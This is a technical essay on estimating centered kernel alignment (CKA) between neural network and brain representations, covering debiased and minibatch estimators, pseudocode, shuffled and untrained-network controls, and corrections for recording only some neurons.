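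Batching reduces precision much less when the systems are clearly related. Most of the error in their score comes from which inputs happen to be in the sample, and batching doesn't change that part. With one Gaussian feature per system, a population CKA of 0.5 and 6,400 inputs, the standard error is about 0.009 whether or not the inputs are split into batches of 64.

### Exact computation with limited memory

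The unbiased formula needs only the sum of the Gram matrices' cell-by-cell products and the total of each row. A program can therefore compute K and L one block of rows at a time, adding each block's contribution to the sums and then discarding the block. For 25,000 inputs, a block of 500 rows takes 50 megabytes per system in single precision, while a whole Gram matrix takes 2.5 gigabytes. The result is the same as for the full matrix, apart from rounding. *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) likewise computes HSIC without multiplying one Gram matrix by the other.

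In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, Armenta (2026) used 25,000 photographs to compare image classifiers with rescaled copies that compute exactly the same function. His program processes the Gram matrix in blocks of rows but joins them before applying the unbiased estimator, so the blocks make the data easier to read and write without changing the estimate. Debiased CKA was between 0.90 and 0.94. In a separate run with 2,048 photographs, he shuffled the pairing, and all three networks scored 0.0005 or less. Chance scores for that many inputs have a standard deviation of 0.0007, so these values are about what a correct program should give.

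Another exact method for linear CKA never forms a Gram matrix. The sum of the cell-by-cell products of two centered Gram matrices equals the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY, where X and Y are the centered features. XᵀY has p rows and q columns however many inputs there are, and it is a sum over inputs, so a program can add it up batch by batch. The batches introduce no error because the program squares the entries only after adding all the batches together. The debiased version also needs each input's squared distance from the mean in both systems, and the Google notebook includes the formula.

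Whether the cross-product matrix or the Gram matrix takes less memory depends on the numbers of inputs and features. Armenta's networks have at most 2,048 features in the layer he compared, so a cross-product matrix would have had about 4 million entries, compared with 625 million in the Gram matrix. For the convolutional layer with 163,840 features, the cross-product matrix with itself would take more than 100 gigabytes, while the Gram matrix of 10,000 photographs takes only 0.4 gigabytes. Chen and colleagues choose whichever intermediate matrix is smaller. They have 1,800 inputs, and one of their visual encoders produces 80 features for each while the other produces 13,056. A Gaussian kernel requires the Gram matrix.

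An exact method is the better default for a single pair of layers. Minibatches are still useful for comparing hundreds of layers at once, as Nguyen and colleagues did, because a program can score all the pairs as each batch passes through the network, without storing the features.

### Pseudocode

All three procedures return debiased CKA or its minibatch approximation. They need at least four inputs, or four per batch, and should keep their running sums in double precision. If either term under the square root is zero, the score is 0 by convention.

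The row-block method works for any kernels k and l:

```
function HSIC(t, r, s, n):
    # t: sum of cell-by-cell products, diagonals excluded
    # r, s: row sums of the two Gram matrices, diagonals excluded
    return ( t + sum(r)*sum(s) / ((n-1)*(n-2))
               - 2*dot(r, s) / (n-2) ) / (n*(n-3))

function SUMS(X, Y, block_size):
    n = number of rows of X
    KL = KK = LL = 0
    r = s = vector of n zeros
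    for each block B of up to block_size row numbers:
        K = k(X[B], X)                 # one row per input in B, n columns
        L = l(Y[B], Y)
        for each input i in B:
            set its similarity with itself to 0 in K and in L
        KL += sum of K*L               # products cell by cell
        KK += sum of K*K
        LL += sum of L*L
        r[B] = row sums of K
        s[B] = row sums of L
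    return KL, KK, LL, r, s

function EXACT_CKA(X, Y, block_size):
    n = number of rows of X
    KL, KK, LL, r, s = SUMS(X, Y, block_size)
    return HSIC(KL, r, s, n) / sqrt( HSIC(KK, r, r, n) * HSIC(LL, s, s, n) )
```

Minibatch CKA uses the same functions but divides only once, after the last batch. The number of batches cancels, so sums can replace the means:

```
function MINIBATCH_CKA(X, Y, b, passes):
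    xy = xx = yy = 0
    repeat passes times:
        put the inputs in a new random order, the same for X and Y
        for each full batch of b inputs:           # drop any remainder
            KL, KK, LL, r, s = SUMS(X[batch], Y[batch], b)
            xy += HSIC(KL, r, s, b)
            xx += HSIC(KK, r, r, b)
            yy += HSIC(LL, s, s, b)
    return xy / sqrt(xx * yy)
```

For linear CKA with fewer features than inputs, the exact calculation takes two passes through the data, one for the means and one for the cross-products:

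```
function LINEAR_CKA(X, Y):
    n = number of rows of X
    mx, my = feature means of X and Y              # first pass
    Cxy = Cxx = Cyy = matrices of zeros
    uv = uu = vv = tu = tv = 0
    for each batch of rows:                        # second pass
        A = X[batch] - mx
        B = Y[batch] - my
        Cxy += A'B;  Cxx += A'A;  Cyy += B'B       # ' means transpose
        u = squared length of each row of A
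        v = squared length of each row of B
        uv += dot(u, v);  uu += dot(u, u);  vv += dot(v, v)
        tu += sum(u);     tv += sum(v)

    function H(C, w, a, b):
        return (sum of squared entries of C) - n/(n-2)*w
               + a*b / ((n-1)*(n-2))

    return H(Cxy, uv, tu, tv) / sqrt( H(Cxx, uu, tu, tu) * H(Cyy, vv, tv, tv) )
```

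## Random, shuffled and untrained controls (2019 to 2026)

Google's notebook has offered debiased CKA since 2019, but papers kept reporting plug-in scores. Murphy and colleagues list several studies that use CKA to compare networks with brains, or to train networks to resemble them, without specifying the debiased version.

One way to check a CKA score without theory is to recompute it on data that should score low. Researchers have used random numbers, real data in shuffled order and untrained networks. These controls often give different results because each keeps some properties of the original data and destroys others.

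### The modified RV on network layers

Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner (2019), in *The effect of task and training on intermediate representations*, brought the correction from statistics into deep learning in the same year that CKA was introduced there. They compared layers with the modified RV coefficient, which deletes the diagonals of the Gram matrices, because it behaves like CKA but depends less on the size of the data set. Murphy and colleagues credit them with pointing out that plug-in CKA is inflated.

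Their networks shared one architecture but differed in training. According to *Random Networks*, a post on Thompson's website, the aim was to find out why freeze training works so well when a network moves to a new task. The post describes the modified RV as a special case of CKA, but strictly, only the plain RV is one. The modified RV's remaining bias is only about 0.01 with 1,000 inputs and 10,000 independent features per layer.

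### Random numbers in place of a brain

Murphy and colleagues first compared random matrices, and debiased CKA, like the modified RV, stayed near zero. They write that random data can drive plug-in CKA to its maximum. This is true when both matrices have far more features than inputs, but in their own test the fixed matrix limits the expected score to about 0.71.

They then used THINGS, a public collection of brain responses to photographs of objects. The fMRI data, which track blood flow, covered three people and 720 photographs. The MEG data, which record magnetic fields outside the head, covered three people and 1,854 photographs. Murphy and colleagues ran the same photographs through two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. The stages of CORnet-S are modeled on the mammalian visual system.

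The random control paired the networks' responses with Gaussian noise of the same shape as the brain data. Both networks had high plug-in scores with this noise.

The size of a brain region strongly affects its plug-in CKA score. Primary visual cortex (V1) had 997 voxels on average, and the left fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, had 112. In the formula for independent noise, each system contributes a factor of √(p/(n + p)). With 720 photographs, this factor is 0.76 for V1 and 0.37 for the face area. Noise with the same dimensions as the V1 data therefore scores about twice as high as noise with the dimensions of the face area data, whichever network layer we compare them with. Because of this, ranking regions by plug-in CKA could end up ordering them by size.

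The factor also rises with MEG when the analyst includes more time points. Murphy and colleagues used 39 sensors at the back of the head. Averaging each sensor over a short window gives 39 features and a factor of 0.14. Keeping every measurement from a 100-millisecond window, at their sampling rate of 200 Hz, gives 780 features and a factor of 0.54.

### Shuffled brain data

Random numbers are a crude stand-in for a brain because real voxels correlate with one another. Murphy and colleagues therefore also shuffled the real responses. They present the scores as curves over the layers of each network, with this pattern:

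| Brain data | Plug-in CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | High | About 0 |
| fMRI, shuffled | Above 0, rising over the layers | About 0 |
| fMRI, true pairing | Slightly higher than shuffled | Small but positive |
| MEG, shuffled | Above 0, rising over the layers | About 0 |
| MEG, true pairing | Same as shuffled | About 0 |

The plug-in curves also rise when the data are shuffled, so the trend cannot come from the photographs. Without this control, the rise would look like evidence of which layers resemble the brain.

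Murphy and colleagues suggest that plug-in CKA responds partly to a general pattern in brain data, such as the typical form of fMRI responses to images. A simpler explanation follows from the formula for the null baseline, in which the average score over all shuffles depends only on the number of inputs and the two effective dimensions. The curve therefore rises wherever a layer's effective dimension does, even if the network and the brain have no pattern in common.

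The same formula explains why random numbers score higher than shuffled data. The factor for V1 would be 0.76 if its 997 voxels were independent, but 0.16 if they correlated so strongly that their effective dimension was 20. Murphy and colleagues also tried noise that matched each voxel's mean and standard deviation, and the results did not change. This is consistent with the formula, because centering removes the means and matching the standard deviations does not make the voxels correlate.

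They noticed that the true pairing beat the shuffled one by roughly the size of the debiased score. We can derive this from the formula that links the plug-in and debiased numerators. If all inputs are equally far from the average input in both systems, then

plug-in CKA − null baseline = debiased CKA × √[ (1 − b_K)(1 − b_L) ]

where b_K and b_L are the two measured effective dimensions divided by n − 1. With 720 photographs and effective dimensions of 20, the baseline is 0.028 and the square root is 0.97. A debiased score of 0.05 then goes with a plug-in score of about 0.077.

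### What the brain comparison found

With debiased CKA, Murphy and colleagues recovered a result that neuroscientists had reported a decade earlier using other methods. Early visual areas are more similar to a network's lower layers, and later areas are more similar to its upper layers. This is a good argument for debiasing, because the correction removed the false trend and left a pattern that other evidence supports.

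They also shuffled only some of the photographs, in steps from 0% to 100%, and compared two brain areas with the first three layers of ResNet18. The debiased score for V1 fell gradually. The score for the left parahippocampal place area, which responds to scenes, started near zero and stayed there. The V1 score should fall along a curve, because a pair of photographs keeps its contribution only if neither photograph is shuffled. Shuffling half of them therefore leaves about a quarter of the original score.

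Murphy and colleagues suspect that the debiased fMRI scores were small because the number of images was limited. I doubt this, because having few inputs makes a debiased score noisier but lowers its average very little. Measurement noise is a likelier cause, since it increases the brain data's HSIC with itself, which is in CKA's denominator, and adds nothing to the numerator. Chun and colleagues object that the debiasing correction ignores the neurons missing from a recording.

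Using debiased CKA, Murphy and colleagues found no similarity between the MEG data and either network. They note that they tried only one way of cleaning the data and that others might reveal a relation. Their plots also don't rule out a weak similarity. With 1,854 inputs, the standard deviation of chance scores is about 0.0008, so a debiased score of 0.003 could be significant and still look like zero on a graph.

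They shuffled each participant's data five times and averaged the results. This is enough for a control, but it is not a permutation test, and five shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/6. A few hundred more would have taken little compute and shown whether the MEG scores exceed chance.

### Noise that raises the score

Few inputs and a lot of noise make plug-in CKA risky for brain recordings, but it can also be risky for language models. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, May 2026) includes an example in which it could have misled its users.

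In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-14B was given the captions of 1,024 images and asked to imagine each scene. Its internal states were compared with those of DINOv2, a vision model that had processed the images. Debiased CKA was 0.41 when the language model's states were averaged over all 128 generated tokens (word fragments), compared with 0.29 for the best single token.

Averaging also reduces noise, which alone could have explained the gain. One control added random noise to the averaged states 100 times and recomputed the score. With the true pairing of captions and images, the noise lowered debiased CKA, as expected. With shuffled pairs, the states scored about the same with and without the added noise, so noise reduction does not create similarity between unrelated data.

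Plug-in CKA failed this check. Wang and colleagues report that it increased when they added noise or shuffled the pairs. Noise can raise the score because it spreads variance over thousands of features, which raises the effective dimension. Suppose two systems each have an effective dimension of 20, and their population CKA is 0.400. Adding noise to one of them, spread evenly over 5,000 features and with the same total variance as the signal, lowers the population CKA to 0.398 but raises the expected plug-in score from 0.412 to 0.417. For an unrelated pair, noise with four times the signal's variance raises the baseline from 0.019 to 0.077.

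Shuffling alone doesn't change the effective dimension of either representation, so it should lower the plug-in score of a related pair to the null baseline. The increase reported for shuffled pairs is presumably the gap between the noisy and noise-free states.

Their paper also shows why a "shuffled" control needs to specify what was shuffled. When they put the generated words in random order and fed the text back to the model, similarity to the images fell but stayed above chance. When they shuffled which caption belonged to which image, similarity fell to the level of unrelated data. Text about a dog is still about a dog after its words are scrambled, so the first control tests whether word order matters, and only the second tests whether the two systems are related at all.

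### Why untrained networks agree

Two untrained networks can have a high debiased CKA score and a very small p-value in a permutation test that shuffles the pairs a thousand times.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks from a trained ResNet-18, each by adding large random noise to its weights. On 20 images from CIFAR-10, the first layers of the two random networks had a CKA of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for a trained network and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10.

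The 0.99 is a plug-in score from 20 images, so sampling bias may account for part of it. But Cui and colleagues found the same problem on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, where the bias should be small. *What shapes feature representations?*, a 2020 study using representational similarity analysis, also found that untrained models have some similarity to trained ones.

Two untrained networks can have similar representations because they receive the same photographs. Two pictures of a white dog on snow, for example, have similar pixels, and a layer with random weights will usually give them similar responses. Each random layer roughly preserves the geometry of its inputs, so the layers' geometries are also similar to each other.

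Debiasing doesn't remove this agreement because the population CKA is itself high, and using more photographs only makes the estimate more precise. A permutation test correctly rejects independence because both sets of responses depend on the same photographs.

### How many features it takes

Gröger and colleagues seem to contradict this. They fed the same random Gaussian inputs to pairs of independent random networks, some linear and some with nonlinear layers. Plug-in CKA rose with network width, but null-calibrated CKA, whose zero is set at a threshold from the shuffled scores, stayed at zero. They conclude that when unrelated networks share inputs, width inflates CKA without any real convergence.

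We can work out when each result should occur. Suppose a linear layer has d features, each a weighted sum of the input values with independent Gaussian weights, and a second layer has d features with weights of its own. Let D be the effective dimension of the inputs themselves, with unlimited inputs. Averaging the numerator and the denominator over all possible weights gives

population CKA ≈ d / (d + D + 1)

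Each feature is a random function of the input. With many features, the randomness averages out and both layers reproduce the input's geometry, but if there are few features and the input is complicated, each layer captures a different small part of it.

| Effective dimension of the inputs | 128 features per layer | 2,048 features per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
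| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, but neighboring pixels are so alike that the effective dimension is probably nearer to ten. Random layers should then agree almost perfectly, as Cui and colleagues observed. (Convolutional layers reuse their weights across the image, so the formula is only a rough guide to them.)

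Gaussian inputs with m independent values of equal variance have an effective dimension of m. For calibrated CKA to look like zero on a graph, say below 0.02, m must be about 50 times the number of features. For it to be exactly zero in a typical run with 1,024 inputs, m must be more than 400 times the number of features, which is about 56,000 for a layer with 128 features.

Gröger and colleagues do not state their input dimension in the text. If it was far larger than the network width, their reported value of zero is correct and consistent with Cui and colleagues' results. If it equaled the width, the population CKA for linear layers would be about 0.5, and a good correction should have kept it near that value. Either way, their conclusion about unrelated networks does not hold for inputs in general. This also applies to nonlinear networks, because very wide random networks of the same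 design approach the same Gram matrix.

The disagreement is partly about the null hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues define chance as no relationship between the two sets of responses beyond the statistics of each set, and shuffling simulates this condition. Two random networks that process the same photographs do not meet this definition, because their responses are related even though the networks have learned nothing in common.

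### Regressing out the inputs

Cui and colleagues propose to subtract the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs explain. Let K⁰ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs, for example of the pixel values. The adjustment has three steps:

1. Find the number α that makes αK⁰ as close as possible to K. This is an ordinary regression with one data point per cell of the matrix.
2. Subtract, leaving K − αK⁰, and do the same for L with its own α.
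3. Set any negative eigenvalues of the two remainders to zero, and compute plug-in CKA from the results.

They call the score deconfounded CKA, or dCKA. The "d" doesn't stand for debiased, and the finite-sample bias remains.

If we skip the removal of negative eigenvalues, the adjusted score is a partial correlation. Write c for the CKA between the two networks, and a and b for the CKA of each network with the inputs. Then

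adjusted score = (c − ab) / √[ (1 − a²)(1 − b²) ]

Suppose each network has a CKA of 0.9 with the pixels. If their CKA with each other is 0.81, the adjusted score is 0, because the pixels account for all of the networks' similarity. If their CKA is 0.95, the adjusted score is 0.74. For the random linear layers above, c equals ab on average, so the formula removes their similarity completely.

Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero brings back some of the upward bias. Two centered matrices without negative eigenvalues can't have a negative CKA, so chance agreement no longer cancels out. For two random linear layers that are much wider than their inputs, with independent input values of equal variance, the adjusted score is about 0.36 instead of 0, even with unlimited inputs. In the example with 20 photographs, the adjustment lowered the score of the random networks from 0.99 to 0.43 and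 that of the trained pair from 0.95 to 0.72. The trained pair now scores higher, as it should, but 0.43 is not evidence that the random networks share anything beyond the pixels.

Székely and Rizzo designed U-centering for this kind of subtraction, and with it the eigenvalues don't need repair. Putting debiased CKA values into the partial correlation formula gives the same kind of score. I would prefer this to the clipped version because it also removes most of the finite-sample bias.

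### What the adjustment improves

In the main experiment, Cui and colleagues trained 50 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and compared each with one trained on ImageNet. For each of eight blocks of layers, they counted how many pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. On average over the blocks, the adjustment raised the share of such pairs from 0.24 to 0.50 for CKA and from 0.02 to 0.25 for representational similarity analysis.

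A preprint of the paper has a more detailed version that makes random networks in two ways. One adds large noise to the trained weights. The other shuffles the weights within each layer, which keeps their overall distribution.

| Block | CKA, noisy weights | Adjusted, noisy weights | CKA, shuffled weights | Adjusted, shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
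| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In block 3, ordinary CKA identifies either every trained pair or none, depending on how the random networks' weights are set. The trained networks and their scores are the same in both cases. A paper that reports an untrained baseline should therefore state exactly how the baseline's weights were set.

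In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored much lower than the random ones. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the two training sets containing different classes of images, which lead to different high-level features. Training can thus make networks less alike. A trained pair that scores below the untrained baseline may still have learned something in common, because training also removes some of the similarity that comes from the inputs.

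They also tried subtracting each network's previous block instead of the raw inputs. This raised the average share from 0.51 to 0.62 with shuffled weights but lowered it from 0.50 to 0.45 with noisy weights. Subtracting the previous block also discards everything that the earlier layers contributed. They leave open how to treat deep layers.

The other experiments ask whether the adjusted score agrees better with something we know independently:

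- **Small changes to a network.** Cui and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to a trained network and checked whether less noise meant a clearly higher similarity to the original. Over 19 kinds of corrupted image, this was true in 18% of comparisons with CKA and 29% with the adjustment. With uncorrupted images, the shares were 65% and 80%.
- **Further training in other domains.** They gave a pretrained network further training on one of four languages, or one of four styles of image. It should change more when the new domain is less like the old one. The rank correlation between domain similarity and CKA was −0.23 for languages and 0.68 for images. After the adjustment, it was 0.72 and 0.75.
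- **Accuracy on corrupted images.** Networks that resemble the most accurate one should have similar accuracy. The rank correlation rose only from 0.139 to 0.145.

The language result is the most impressive. Ordinary CKA was especially high for the network further trained on Russian, even though Russian was the least like English of the languages compared. Cui and colleagues computed each score on text in the new language, and the Russian sentences themselves made the two networks look alike. But four languages are very few for a rank correlation, and the small standard errors (about 0.02) reflect variation across repeated training runs, not across languages. The improvement in the accuracy experiment is too small to matter in practice.

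Cui and colleagues expect the adjustment to lead to the same conclusions as CKA for networks trained and tested on the same kind of data. They advise against it in some neuroscience studies, where the geometry of the inputs may be part of what a researcher wants to compare. For example, if V1 and a network both preserve the brightness of a photograph, subtracting pixel similarity could remove a real property of V1 from the comparison.

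### Choosing a control

| Control | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | The numbers of inputs and features | How high could the score be because of the shape of the data? |
| Shuffled pairs | Each system's own geometry | Do the two systems respond to the inputs in related ways? |
| Untrained network | The inputs, the pairing and the architecture | Did training change the similarity? |
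| Regression on the inputs | Whatever the input geometry does not explain linearly | Do the systems agree about more than the raw inputs? |

Debiased CKA averages 0 for both shuffled pairs and random numbers, so running a few of either mostly helps catch programming errors.

An untrained control's score depends on the architecture, the weights and the photographs, so researchers have to measure it, preferably with many random networks because a single one may be unusual. To test whether training makes a network more like V1, for instance, they should compare V1 with trained and untrained copies of that network on the same photographs. Comparing two untrained networks with each other, as Cui and colleagues did, would be the wrong baseline for that question because it involves no brain data.

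## Estimating CKA when only some neurons are recorded (2025)

Debiased CKA corrects for the limited number of photographs in an experiment but not for the limited number of neurons. An electrode array in V1 picks up only a tiny fraction of the neurons there. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Limited Inputs and Features*, show that this can make the debiased score far too low, even when two populations of neurons represent every photograph in the same way. (An earlier version of the paper had "Sparsely Sampled" in its title instead of "Limited".)

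### Pairs of a neuron with itself

Suppose we have unlimited photographs, so that only the neurons are a sample. With the inner product as the kernel, HSIC is the sum of squared covariances over all pairs of features. Dividing by the number of pairs gives an average, which we can compare between recordings of different sizes.

The numerator of CKA averages squared covariances over pairs of neurons, one from each population, and a random sample of neurons estimates this average without bias. In the denominator, both neurons come from the same population, so some pairs join a neuron with itself. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which is usually much larger than its covariance with any other neuron. In a recording of 200 neurons, these self-pairs are common enough to inflate the denominator noticeably, though their effect is negligible in a population of millions.

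Suppose every neuron has variance 1, and let γ be the effective dimension the population would have with unlimited neurons and inputs. The squared covariance between two different neurons then averages 1/γ. If γ is 300 and 200 neurons are recorded, the 39,800 pairs of different neurons add about 133 to the sum of squared covariances. Each neuron paired with itself adds 1, for another 200. These self-pairs are 0.5% of all pairs, but they make the average 2.5 times as large as it should be.

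In general, recording Q neurons multiplies a population's average by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. CKA divides by the square root of two such averages, which gives the formula of Chun and colleagues:

expected debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √[ (1 + (γ_a − 1)/Q_a) · (1 + (γ_b − 1)/Q_b) ]

The subscripts a and b stand for the two populations. "True" means the value with unlimited inputs and every neuron included. We can call this full-population CKA to distinguish it from population CKA, which assumes unlimited inputs but only the recorded features. The table gives the expected debiased score when full-population CKA is 1 and both populations have the same γ and Q.

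| Effective dimension γ | 50 neurons | 200 neurons | 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 300 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

Showing more photographs doesn't reduce the shrinkage. The formula assumes that all neurons vary equally, and the score shrinks more when they don't. If half of the recorded neurons never respond, the score shrinks about as much as if only the other half had been recorded.

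Bossio Botero and Kriegeskorte show that sampling single neurons at random does not distort the distances between activity patterns. CKA still shrinks because its denominator squares the entries of the Gram matrix. Each entry is right on average but has random error from the choice of neurons, and the average square of a noisy number is larger than the square of its average, so the error makes the denominator too large.

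### What the shrinkage does to comparisons

The shrinkage factor doesn't depend on how similar the two systems are. If we compare many layers of a network with one recording from V1, the recording shrinks all the debiased scores by the same factor, so the ranking of the layers stays the same.

Comparing brain regions is riskier. Suppose we record 50 neurons in each of two regions and compare each region with a network in which we observe every unit. One region has a γ of 300 and a full-population CKA of 0.6 with the network, and the other has a γ of 20 and a CKA of 0.4. Their expected debiased scores are 0.23 and 0.34, so the region less similar to the network has the higher expected score.

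Plug-in CKA has both this downward bias and an upward bias from the limited number of inputs, and the two partly offset each other. With 200 inputs, 200 neurons on each side and a γ of 300, a longer formula from Chun and colleagues gives an expected plug-in score of about 0.62 for two identical populations. Debiasing removes only the upward bias and leaves 0.40, which is further from the true value of 1. I don't think this favors the plug-in score, because the amount of offset depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons.

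### Leaving out the self-pairs

Chun and colleagues correct the denominator by averaging only over pairs of different neurons. They derive a long expression for this, but for linear CKA we can write it with the unbiased estimator HSIC_u. Let K be the Gram matrix of all Q neurons in a recording X, and let K_α be the Gram matrix of neuron α alone. The corrected HSIC of the recording with itself is

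HSIC_c(X, X) = [ HSIC_u(K, K) − Σ_α HSIC_u(K_α, K_α) ] / [ Q(Q − 1) ]

The subtraction removes the Q self-pairs, and Q(Q − 1) counts the pairs that remain. The numerator needs no subtraction if the two recordings have no neurons in common, so the corrected score is

corrected CKA = [ HSIC_u(K, L) / (Q_a Q_b) ] / √( HSIC_c(X, X) · HSIC_c(Y, Y) )

The extra terms are cheap to compute. For one neuron with centered responses to n inputs, let S be the sum of their squares and F the sum of their fourth powers. Then

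n(n − 3) · HSIC_u(K_α, K_α) = S² · [ 1 + 1/((n − 1)(n − 2)) ] − F · n/(n − 2)

Shuffling the inputs leaves the denominator unchanged, as with debiased CKA. So as long as the denominator exists, the null baseline is still 0 and the permutation p-value is the same. The correction increases the spread of chance scores by the same factor as the score itself, so it can't make a weak relation easier to detect.

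The corrected score is still a ratio, so it has a bias of order 1/n + 1/Q. If several laboratories record different neurons and show different images, averaging their HSIC estimates before dividing reduces this bias in proportion to the number of laboratories. In simulations by Chun and colleagues, this averaging made a visible difference only with very few neurons.

With the correction, the score is also no longer guaranteed to lie between −1 and 1. When the true value is 1, as in two of the tests below, a nearly unbiased estimate must exceed 1 in some samples. HSIC_c can also be negative, unlike the denominator terms of debiased CKA.

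It may be tempting to skip all this, measure the effective dimension in the recording and divide by the shrinkage formula. This corrects too little, because the measured value is itself too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive the approximation

1/(measured dimension) ≈ 1/n + 1/Q + 1/γ

With 200 inputs, 200 neurons and a γ of 300, the measured dimension is about 75. Putting 75 into the shrinkage formula would raise the score from 0.40 to only 0.55.

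### Simulated neurons and split electrodes

In the main simulation, each input is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and each neuron responds with a weighted sum of them. The weights are random and have the same distribution in both populations. Full-population CKA is therefore 1, and γ equals d. Chun and colleagues varied the number of inputs, the number of neurons and d one at a time from a baseline of 200 inputs, 200 neurons and a d of 300. The debiased score followed the shrinkage formula, while the corrected score stayed near 1, even with few neurons.

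The real data come from two monkeys that saw about 20,000 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. The monkeys had 1,046 and 960 electrodes in the visual areas V1, V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), which process an image in that order. Each electrode measures the combined spiking of nearby neurons.

Chun and colleagues compared recordings from two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain area of the same monkey. Both sets sample the same population, so full-population CKA is 1. With 2,000 photographs, plug-in and debiased CKA were nearly equal, but both were far below 1 and depended strongly on the number of electrodes. The corrected score was close to 1 even with very few electrodes.

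Splitting the recorded neurons at random tests the algebra well but is a weaker test of the sampling assumption, because electrode arrays cover small patches of cortex and both halves come from the same patches. If those patches aren't typical of V1, comparing the halves won't show it. Two electrodes that pick up the same neuron would also act like a self-pair, which the correction doesn't remove. The paper on dimensionality discusses weighting the sampled neurons when their distribution differs from that of the whole region.

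### Between animals, and between animals and networks

Comparing the same area in the two monkeys gave corrected scores of about 0.6 in V1, 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in IT. Chun and colleagues conclude that V1 is relatively conserved between individuals and that similarity decreases at later stages of visual processing.

Noise may explain part of the decrease. Leaving out self-pairs removes noise that is independent between electrodes, but not noise that several electrodes share, such as a change in the monkey's alertness. Shared noise raises the denominator without raising the similarity between animals. The split-electrode test can't detect this, because shared noise affects both sets of electrodes and so raises the numerator too.

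A further experiment suggests that the effect is real. Chun and colleagues compared responses of the same electrodes to the same 100 images across 30 presentations. Here the numerator also contains self-pairs, which the estimator removes. The corrected similarity between presentations was clearly lower in IT than in V1 and V4. If we had such a score for each animal on the images in question, we could divide the between-animal score by the square root of the product of the two scores, which would cancel the shared noise. The dimensionality paper also describes a noise correction that needs only two presentations, and extends it to more presentations for correlated noise.

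The comparison with networks used 1,000 photographs and two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, which Murphy and colleagues had also used. All three estimators matched V1 with early layers and IT with late layers. We'd expect this for the debiased and corrected scores, because the number of electrodes rescales the scores for all layers together. The estimators agreed closely for V1. For V4 and IT, the plug-in and debiased scores were much lower than the corrected one and were still changing when the analysis included every electrode.

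On the corrected scale, the best layer for IT scores lower than the best layer for V1. But similarity between animals drops by a similar factor, so Chun and colleagues conclude that the networks come about equally close to the between-animal level in all three areas. I'm not convinced, because a between-animal score includes noise from two monkeys, while a network's score includes noise from only one. If the similarity between presentations were 0.5 in both animals, noise would multiply the network's score by 0.71 and the between-animal score by 0.5. The network would look closer to the between-animal level than it is, and more so in IT, where responses vary most.

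Chun and colleagues also use CKA to compare how one brain area represents two categories of object. Both sides of the comparison share the same neurons, so the neurons serve as inputs and the images in each category serve as features. A low CKA would mean that the area represents the two categories differently. In V1, the corrected score was near 1 for every pair of categories, which fits the usual view that V1 neurons act as simple filters. Debiased CKA was lower and would have suggested that V1 already separates object categories. In IT, the corrected score was near 1 for pairs of artificial objects but lower for natural ones.

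### A random-matrix account

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) reaches the same conclusion with different mathematics. It holds the set of images fixed and analyzes how sampling neurons changes the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix, which are the main patterns of variation across the images. With few neurons, the weaker patterns mix, and the measured eigenvectors no longer point in the true directions.

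A classic result shows that this can be abrupt. If one pattern stands out from otherwise equal ones, the measured eigenvector resembles it only when the pattern's strength exceeds a threshold that depends on the ratio of images to neurons. Below the threshold, the two are almost unrelated.

The correction assumes that the eigenvalues of the full population follow a power law and estimates how fast they fall. From this it computes how much the measured eigenvectors have mixed on average. It then searches for the similarities between the original patterns that best explain the measured similarities, but it can recover only the strongest patterns.

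Unlike a single corrected score, the method shows which patterns two systems share. However, it needs the power-law assumption, while leaving out self-pairs only requires a random sample of neurons. It also has a different target, the plug-in CKA for the chosen images with all neurons included, which still has the upward bias that comes from using few images. Canatar and Chung are authors of both papers, so the agreement between the papers isn't independent confirmation.

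### Why random matrices can't test this

Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA between random matrices stays near 0 however many features the matrices have. Chun and colleagues criticize them for treating this as evidence that the score is also insensitive to the number of features in real data.

The criticism is correct. The true CKA of unrelated random matrices is 0, and multiplying 0 by any shrinkage factor gives 0, so the test could only detect a bias that adds to the score. Chun and colleagues also point out that the plug-in score of random matrices falls to 0 as the number of inputs grows, even if the number of neurons stays the same. The inflation that Murphy and colleagues removed therefore came from sampling inputs, although more features make it larger.

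Testing for shrinkage requires related data. One way is to take two recordings with a known positive similarity, remove features at random and check whether the score changes.

### The objection from simulated noise

Gröger and colleagues used simulated data with 1,024 inputs to compare several corrections, including a version of the estimator that they call "dep-cols" CKA. When the two systems shared a signal, debiased CKA and their own null-calibrated score agreed closely, while dep-cols CKA stayed near its maximum for every number of features. When the systems were unrelated, dep-cols CKA fluctuated around 0 with high variance.

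They say that the estimator corrects for dependence between columns (features), which their data don't have. I think this is wrong. The estimator corrects for pairing a column with itself in the denominator. After it removes those pairs, the denominator contains only covariances between different columns, so the estimator needs some dependence between columns to work.

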